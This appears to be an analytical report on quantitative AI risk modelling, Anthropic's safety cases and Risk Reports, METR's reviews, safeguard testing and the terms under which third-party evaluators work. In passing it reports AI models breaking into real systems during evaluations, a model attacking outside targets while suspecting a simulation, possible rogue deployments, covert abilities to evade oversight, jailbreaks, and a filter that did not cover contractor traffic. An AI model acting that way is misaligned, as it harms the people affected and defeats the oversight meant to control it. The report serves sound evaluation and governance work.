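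Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results. The median rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when respondents imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without.

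A fivefold uplift therefore raised the estimated risk a little more than twofold. That is what one would expect if about a third of the risk grew in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same:

0.3% × (2/3 + 5 × 1/3) = 0.7%

The respondents may not have reasoned this way, but the calculation shows why uplift and risk can grow at different rates. For instance, the forecast includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on whether a chatbot can teach a novice.

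### Multiplying the factors

Cyber attacks are easier to model than epidemics because they happen constantly and leave financial losses behind. The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the expected loss from one kind of attack into four factors:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

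An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $36 million |

The loss becomes 3.6 times as large, although no factor more than doubles, because the increases multiply: 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.6. To estimate each factor's share of the rise, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the increases. By this method, the higher chance of success accounts for 54% of the rise, the extra attempts for 32% and the extra attackers for 14%.

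The factor that contributes most to the rise may not be the one that adds the most uncertainty to the total. The next table starts from the $36 million case and varies one input at a time across an invented range.

| Input varied | Range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 to 150 | $30 million to $45 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 2 to 4 | $24 million to $48 million |
| Damage per success | $4 million to $8 million | $29 million to $58 million |
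| Chance of success | 0.5% to 5% | $9 million to $90 million |

The chance of success is the largest source of uncertainty here, because its highest value is ten times its lowest. At the lowest value, the expected loss is smaller than it was without AI. An analyst with money for one more study should spend it on this input, since even an exact count of attackers would leave most of the uncertainty.

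The formula also treats the factors as independent, although they often affect each other. The 20 attackers whom AI draws in may be less skilled than the original 100. If their chance of success is 0.5% instead of 2%, the total loss drops from $36 million to $31.5 million. More attempts may also prompt companies to improve their defences. If this halves the 2% chance of success for all 120 attackers, the total loss drops from $36 million to $18 million.

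### Where the inputs come from

Murray and colleagues model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining access to a network and moving between machines. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on success at the step before.

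In the invented example, the 1% could come from four steps with chances of success of 20%, 50%, 50% and 20%. If AI raises one of the 20% steps to 40%, the overall chance doubles. If attackers already succeed at a step 90% of the time, raising that to 100% increases the overall chance by only a ninth. A high benchmark score is therefore much more worrying if it concerns a step at which attackers usually fail.

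The analysts first estimate each factor assuming attackers get no meaningful help from AI. They use crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, and an outside specialist reviews each model. The data are often poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations.

The analysts then link the factors to two benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and ask how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a given level. Neither benchmark covers social engineering, so the analysts extrapolate from technical puzzles to estimate the steps that depend on deceiving people.

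No data show how many more criminals would attempt ransomware if a model could solve a particular puzzle, so experts have to estimate such numbers, in a procedure called expert elicitation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes asking them how likely attackers would be to complete a particular step of an attack if they had a model with a given level of capability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early study of the method, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

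Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop, then gave final estimates. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 such sets of answers from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

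The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Thousands of repetitions would produce a spread of possible annual losses, which shows both the experts' average estimate and their uncertainty.

### What the models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. They rose further with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Existing AI increased expected losses most in the amateur phishing scenario. The results don't show that AI mainly helps either beginners or professionals, and no single factor drove the increase in every scenario.

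In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected losses. One proposed reason is that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the reduction came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

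Ransomware against small companies is the only scenario in which human and simulated experts can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans predicted a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. But the human estimates could equally be too high, as most forecasts of the biology trial were, and no experiment has tested them yet.

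The estimates are also higher because the models assume that attackers can use the AI's capabilities without any safeguards and that defenders don't improve their security. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and recommend using the models for comparisons, such as deciding which attack steps need better defences first.

There are other ways to connect capability to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes one study that looks for the bottlenecks in an attack and measures how much AI reduces the cost of getting past them. This avoids guessing how many criminals exist, but it doesn't estimate losses. Another study, by Luca Righetti, uses historical studies, expert judgment and forecasting to turn capability results into probabilities and damage estimates for bioterrorism.

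### Do the numbers give false precision?

A figure of $36 million looks more exact than the guesses it is based on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and mislead, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources.

SaferAI replies that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which verbal ratings don't. This is a good argument, because anyone who calls a risk "moderate" has also made assumptions about attackers, attempts, success and damage that readers can't see. In the invented example, one analyst might use "moderate" for a loss of $9 million and another for $90 million, and they would appear to agree. Another advantage of numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. The biology trial showed that a forecast of 27% was far too high, whereas a prediction of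 "meaningful uplift" might have been consistent with almost any result.

But a range around the estimate helps only partly, because it reflects the experts' own doubts, and they may all share the same mistake. They may also handle the task badly. One of the nine cyber experts gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

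An average can also hide rare but very large losses. Suppose that 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other one costs $401 million. The average is still $5 million, so the expected annual loss with AI is still $36 million. But with about seven successes a year, there is about a 7% chance each year of at least one $401 million attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extremes poorly, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

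On balance, a report is better with numbers than without them, provided it gives the inputs, range and source of each estimate. The range is essential because the median alone can hide how much respondents disagree. In the outbreak forecasts, the median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference.

### What remains disputed

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent. It lists several problems with the basic method, including the lack of an agreed way to combine capability tests, uplift studies, usage data and incident reports in one model. For example, an analyst who starts from Zhang and colleagues' computer-based biology tasks will assume about three times as much uplift as one who starts from the laboratory trial.

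Some risks also lack the data available for cyber crime. There is no historical rate for AI systems escaping human control, so an estimate would depend almost entirely on expert judgment, and researchers have barely studied the limits of that judgment for frontier AI. The resulting probability could be a useful record of what experts believe, but it would rest on much less evidence than an estimate for ransomware, even if a report presented the two side by side.

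People also disagree about how to add risks together. SaferAI's nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cyber attacks, because the analysts had to define each one narrowly enough to analyse. To add up risks across different areas, a developer would have to combine financial losses with deaths and violations of rights. Some industries let an organisation accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. It is unclear whether that principle suits frontier AI, or whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

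Another dispute concerns marginal risk, the extra risk a model poses compared with what is already available. The April 2026 version of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* asks how to keep measures of marginal risk sensitive to risk that accumulates across many models. If ten successive models each raise expected losses 10% above the previous level, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but expected losses end up about 2.6 times as high as they were before the first model.

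Finally, an estimate needs a limit to compare it with. In aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits and express them as capabilities, so they could not use even an accurate estimate of annual losses to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

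## How do developers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable?

AI developers rarely have a numerical limit for acceptable risk, so they argue in words that the risk left after safeguards is small enough. The argument has to cover the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen may be acceptable to release if filters reliably block those explanations and nobody can steal the model's files, but it may be unacceptable without the filters.

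### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. Whoever writes one has to state a conclusion and show how the evidence leads to it, rather than list test results and leave readers to work out what they imply.

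The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the case Anthropic wants from any developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The claim in the table paraphrases the policy, and the other rows show what could support that claim.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
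| Evidence | Results of attempts to get past the filters, reports from outside researchers, a description of the security controls |
| Assumptions | The filters run on all traffic, and real attackers are no better than the testers |
| Conditions for failure | A reliable way past the filters becomes widely known, or somebody copies the model's files |

The assumptions deserve the closest reading, because testing a filter doesn't show whether it is switched on everywhere. Conditions for failure, like benchmark limits, are most useful when the developer sets them in advance. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the company's assessment.

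Anthropic adopted this format gradually. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In 2025 it published a pilot case for misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend), partly to practise internal and external review before a case mattered. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

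Anthropic's current policy mostly calls for strong arguments and avoids fixed lists of controls, which the company had found too rigid. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

### What version 3 of the policy requires

Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one new model, a Risk Report covers every public model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Internal models matter because a company may use its strongest model on its own research for months without selling it.

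For each threat, Anthropic must describe how the harm could happen, what its models can do, how they tend to behave, and which safeguards are in place. It must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits of its work justify it. It must also report where its safeguards differed from what the previous report described.

Anthropic has to estimate risk in absolute terms, so it can't call a risk small merely because competitors' models are just as dangerous. It may still use that comparison to justify going ahead. If it does this while the risk across the industry is high, it has to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit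 Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve it.

### The reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic assessed four threats in its first Risk Report and devoted most of the analysis to Claude Opus 4.6. It published the second report in August. Benzinga (2026) gives the second report's ratings for automated research and both kinds of weapon.

| Threat | Main grounds in February | February rating | August rating |
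|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | No sign of consistent dangerous goals, limited ability to deceive, monitoring | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | The model can't do the work of researchers | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Filters and security for strong models, limited ability in weak ones | Very low but not negligible | Low |
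| New chemical and biological weapons | The model can't give experts enough help | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Some of these arguments rest on what a model can't do, so they no longer hold when a more capable model is introduced. Arguments based on safeguards can apply to several successive models, but only while the safeguards work, so the safeguards need continuous checking.

For known weapons, Anthropic used both kinds. It kept Claude Sonnet 4 and weaker models under basic safeguards, called ASL-2, and put Opus 4.6 under stricter ones, called ASL-3. Anthropic based this division partly on a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score,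 but every plan in the trial still contained critical failures.

The limit for stricter safeguards was a ratio of 2.8, so Opus 4 was officially below it. But Anthropic gives the model's score as 63% plus or minus 13 points. If the internet-only score is exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0. Anthropic sensibly applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6 because it had already decided that models this strong need ASL-3. It makes sense to save an expensive trial for cases where the result could change the decision. But this trial therefore didn't measure how much help the most capable model would give without its filters, so readers don't know how much danger the filters have to remove.

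### One argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's February argument about automated research is short enough to follow in full. The fear is that AI speeds up technical research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals use the new technology themselves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI research can serve as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development.
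2. Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. As long as it can't do that, the risk is low.
4. Anthropic's other models are weaker.
5. The risk of catastrophe from automated research with any of these models is therefore very low.

Anthropic presented five pieces of evidence on the pace and extent of automation, but most gave the argument little support. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in which OpenAI's reviewers had found many faults. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set, it scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6. The company also tracked the pace of improvement across its models and thought it had been steady for about a year, but had low confidence in this estimate.

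That left a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that no participant thought this more likely than not. Staff said the model had plenty of raw ability but couldn't manage its own work through a vague week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their median estimate was that it made them 100% more productive.

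The model scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic had chosen to use for ruling out the ability to replace a researcher. The test's designer set that limit by judgment, so the score doesn't prove that the model has this ability. But with the limit exceeded, Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on what 16 of its own employees thought.

### METR's review

METR reviewed this section of the report between March and May 2026 and agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains each objection.

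On the first premise, METR thinks models' ability at AI research probably does give early warning of their ability in other fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue for this. Anthropic could, for instance, have compared how close models are to expert performance in several sciences. Without such a comparison, a model's weakness at AI research doesn't show that it would also be weak at weapons research.

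Most of METR's objections concern the survey behind the second premise. The lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance would hardly support a rating of "very low". METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in a percentage.

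Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But the follow-up could only make the model look less capable, because it would not have caught anyone among the other 11 who had misread the question in the opposite direction.

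The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards a low answer. Its title named the safety level the company hoped to rule out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Separately, METR doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its own trials of AI tools with software developers.

METR rated its agreement with the third premise "uncertain", because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes 80% of a project's time and choosing what to study takes the other 20%. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster and people still choose the topics, the project takes this share of its former time:

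0.20 + 0.80/10 = 0.28

The project would finish about 3.6 times faster, although AI had automated only part of it. AI progress also depends on computing power, so it wouldn't necessarily speed up as much, but full automation is still clearly too high a threshold. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry cover models that fully automate *or* dramatically accelerate research, and its only direct evidence on acceleration was the tracking in which it had low confidence.

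METR called several of these issues significant but none critical, because its own tests and months of public use suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any important field. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore probably right. But a safety case has to justify a decision when the developer makes it, and this one became convincing only with evidence from public use that didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February.

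### What METR saw, and what Anthropic agreed to change

Anthropic gave METR a private supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from its tracking of AI progress, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR also used material from an earlier review, including five passages cut from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. The private material added meaningful evidence that the risk was low, but METR still needed outside evidence to agree that it was very low.

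The private material also showed that one of the five staff whom Anthropic contacted again had never directly answered the question, so the claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold was inaccurate. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it published a second version of its review without that objection and one minor one. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the third premise, because correcting the count wouldn't affect them.

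METR was more positive in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also concerns Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. Comparing the two reviews suggests that the problem with the automated research section was partly that it was too short. Anthropic spent dozens of pages on sabotage, covering eight separate pathways to harm, but about five pages on automated research.

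### The August argument about misalignment

The August report's coverage date was 15 July, about a month before publication and close to the longest gap the policy allows. It covered an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company doesn't plan to release it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

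The most elaborate part of the report concerns misalignment. Anthropic divides the risk it analyses into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. It then breaks each kind into three factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

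As Mowshowitz points out, this formula is true by definition, and the hard part is measuring the factors. Anthropic makes several claims to argue that the factors are low. The most important is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. Its evidence is that in tests, models are poor at complex reasoning they don't write down and at disguising their actions.

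This claim supports low estimates for two of the three factors. If models can't hide misbehaviour, the lack of any sign of severe misalignment suggests there is none, and monitoring would probably catch any that existed. If the claim is false, both factors could be much larger. The next table uses invented numbers and treats the harm as fixed.

| Can models hide misbehaviour? | Chance of severe misalignment | Share unprevented | Product |
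|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Yes | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Suppose Anthropic is 95% sure that models can't hide misbehaviour. The overall figure is then:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 9% = 0.545%

This is more than five times the figure in the top row, and over 80% of it comes from the unlikely case in which the claim is wrong. The evidence for the claim therefore matters more than the many other claims that depend on it. Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim is false, many of the others fail too.

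Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. He also asks whether Anthropic would notice trouble. Its models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations, and the company found out only when it reviewed old runs after events at OpenAI.

The objection has some force, but the intrusions don't directly test the monitoring on which the argument depends. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, and they were intentionally run without cyber safeguards. The intrusions do show that a company can have good monitoring in general and still miss what happens in an environment it believed was sealed off.

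Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk because of these incidents and another in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic nevertheless thought its arguments "likely still support" the older, lower rating. Mowshowitz argues more simply that the higher rating is right because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

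On automated research, Anthropic reported that AI had made its work significantly faster, but that it didn't believe AI had doubled its pace. Benzinga adds that the company had become less confident of this judgment because its most concrete tests were reaching their maximum scores. METR had pointed out this weakness in the spring, and it had become more serious by November, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research.

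### How developers test safeguards

Safeguards against misuse usually work in layers. Anthropic's October 2024 plans described four layers. The company controls who gets access, and filters check questions and answers in real time. Other models scan the conversations afterwards, starting with a model that uses little compute and sends anything suspicious to a more capable one. When somebody finds a way past these safeguards (a jailbreak), the company fixes the gap.

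The basic test is to pay people to try to break the safeguards, either through red-teaming or through a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for each weakness they report. Testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions, because someone planning an attack over months needs many answers. Finding no universal jailbreak is weak evidence if only a few people tried for a few hours, so a useful report would state how long skilled people tried, what they obtained, how quickly the company fixed the weaknesses, and how often the filters blocked legitimate questions.

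Red-teaming is also limited by the skill of the red team. Anthropic aims to make its internal team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. This is a sensible target because the company can compare the two groups directly.

Testers can measure how well a filter works but overlook where it runs. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but 5% of traffic never passes through it. The share of dangerous requests that get through is:

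0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%

A test of the filter alone would give 1%. The real figure could be higher than 5.95%, because an attacker who learned about the open route would use it every time.

At Anthropic, the biological filters were missing on traffic from contractors. The Next Web reports that this affected 133 million chats and that the company later corrected its February rating for weapons from "very low" to "low". It also reports that another access path stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of those weeks, gave access to Mythos Preview without blocking filters. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took the model's files or reached customer data.

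Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to be planning an attack, so the number of chats overstates the danger. But the February argument about known weapons relied on the filters, and red-teaming would not have shown that they weren't running on this traffic. A company can easily check for this by sending harmless test requests through every route to the model and counting how many the filters catch.

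In its February 2026 report, the Shanghai laboratory tested a different kind of safeguard, training against manipulation. Even in the best case, more than a third of the shift in the models' opinions remained after training. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining shift is acceptable, which depends on who relies on the models' opinions and for what.

### How developers argue that a model is secure

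These safeguards work only while the model stays on the developer's computers. Someone who steals the model's files can run it without filters, so a safety case for misuse also needs an argument about theft.

No company can claim to be secure against everybody, so developers have to specify which attackers their argument covers. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against most attackers, but in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. For models that could help develop new weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers defend against well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean meeting the fourth level of RAND's security scale.

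Developers test security by hiring people to attack it. Anthropic planned simulated attacks by insiders and through suppliers' software, along with fake model files that would reveal an intruder who accessed them. Such exercises find weaknesses but can't show that none are left. Companies also have good reason to keep the details secret, so public security arguments tend to be lists of controls that readers have to trust will work. An outside reviewer with access to the full results could add the most here.

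### When the author is also the judge

Anthropic decides which threats to assess, chooses the evidence, writes the argument and judges whether it is good enough. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic also judges the benefits. In February it argued that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Part of its reasoning, which a rival could also apply to itself, was that the work keeps Anthropic in a position to do useful things.

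The survey shows how this can distort a report without anybody being dishonest. Anthropic's choices about the wording, the possible answers and the follow-up were each easy to defend, but all of them favoured the conclusion the company hoped to reach. An outside reviewer found the pattern within weeks.

The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that an outsider couldn't assess the conclusion. People within Anthropic's governance make both judgments, though at least 200 employees see the full text and could object. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. It didn't request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. METR reviewed the February section voluntarily, and Anthropic kept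 the right to veto publication but didn't use it.

In Anthropic's favour, it has repeatedly published information that makes it look bad. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some others. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, came to value them because the August report revealed a lot of alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. Self-assessment seems to work tolerably well for revealing facts but less well for drawing conclusions from them, so outside review would be most useful for the reasoning and the final rating.

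### What follows from an unfavourable finding

Before version 3, Anthropic had committed to safeguards that would reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay development or release only in certain circumstances.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
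| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research. The table leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic has no obligation to delay, even if it can't show that its own model is safe. However, Anthropic says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

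Anthropic's reason for the change is that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but by Anthropic's own account, it gave up a firm promise before the problem had arisen. Every other developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, they could all go ahead with models whose risks they privately consider too high.

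The declaration of November 2026 shows how little the new commitments may require. Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close, because OpenAI sells models that meet a "Critical" threshold. Strong evidence that *all* its competitors could make good safety arguments would be just as hard to find. So under the July wording, meeting the threshold probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. It may not even require an outside review, because that rule applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's declaration was about the company's rate of progress.

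OpenAI's framework was stricter as written, since it called for a halt to development at the Critical level, but the company began rewriting it as GPT-6.1 Astra approached that level. OpenAI has held back Astra and Anthropic has held back Model 2, though Axios' account doesn't attribute Anthropic's decision to a rule.

Anthropic must still publish an unfavourable finding, explain why it is going ahead, and get approval from the board and the Trust if its justification depends heavily on what competitors are doing. But the policy doesn't require any particular action at a given rating. The higher rating for misalignment didn't make any new safeguard compulsory, and the policy doesn't specify how high a rating would have to be for the company to stop.

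## Who runs the tests, and under what conditions?

A report's reliability depends on what its testers could see, how long they had, and who could stop them from publishing. The testers may be the developer's own staff, an outside organisation that the developer invites before release, a government institute, or outsiders with only public access. The table shows the conditions each group usually works under.

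| | Developer's own team | Invited organisation | Government institute | Outsider with public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | All, with or without safeguards | Early and near-final versions, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Those the developer agrees to supply | Released products and open-weight models |
| Written reasoning | All of it | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only what the product displays |
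| Internal documents | All | A selection | A selection | None |
| Time | From training onwards | Days to months before release | Depends on the agreement | Unlimited, but only after release |
| Publication | The company decides | The developer can often redact, and sometimes veto | The institute decides, within its agreement | No approval needed |
| Main conflict of interest | The company wants to sell the model | Needs the developer's goodwill and may take its money | Needs the developer's cooperation and serves a government with its own aims | May have sponsors with their own interests |

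Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, objected at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). Rivals can provide a partial check, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The news site VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every useful scenario.

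Government institutes have no product to sell, but they usually need the developer's consent to test a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes among its outside assessors, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Even with such access, the UK institute could not determine how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected its attacks on outside targets.

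Outsiders with only public access can publish freely but see the least. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, could test closed models only through vendors' public interfaces, with any safeguards in place. METR also worked without developers' help on its 2025 assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it marks "No company involvement". Outsiders can do much more with models that anyone can download, including retraining them to remove refusals. Probing a closed product may break its terms of use, which is one reason speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted legal protection for outside testers.

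### What invited testers get, and what they sign

OpenAI described its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, the company gave them early versions of the model and some internal results. Organisations testing cyber and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's raw reasoning and look for deliberate underperformance.

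In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract are confidential, and testers need written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit refusals to those grounds. Even if OpenAI never uses this power to suppress criticism, readers learn little from the absence of a critical report when the developer could have blocked one.

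OpenAI offers to pay all its testers regardless of what they find, and some decline. METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts access and computing time. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because METR can't do most of this work without the developers' cooperation.

Testers are often short of time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models such as o1. METR expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, which it gave as one reason for drawing no conclusion about the model's alignment.

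An outside body can also review the developer's experiments instead of running its own. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing results and details of its method with reviewers. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and explained why it rejected some recommendations. Such a review can find mistakes in the method, but the reviewers have to trust that the developer ran the experiments as described.

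METR got better terms for the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. An evaluator with only public access could not have properly investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

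No company could veto the public report, but each could silently leave the pilot before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

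### The tested model and the released model

Developers keep changing a model until its release, so testers who start with an early version have more time but test something less like what customers will use than those who wait for the launch candidate. OpenAI gave its o3 testers both an early version and a launch candidate. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier, pre-release versions. Such a comparison can show whether a finding from an earlier version still applies to a later one.

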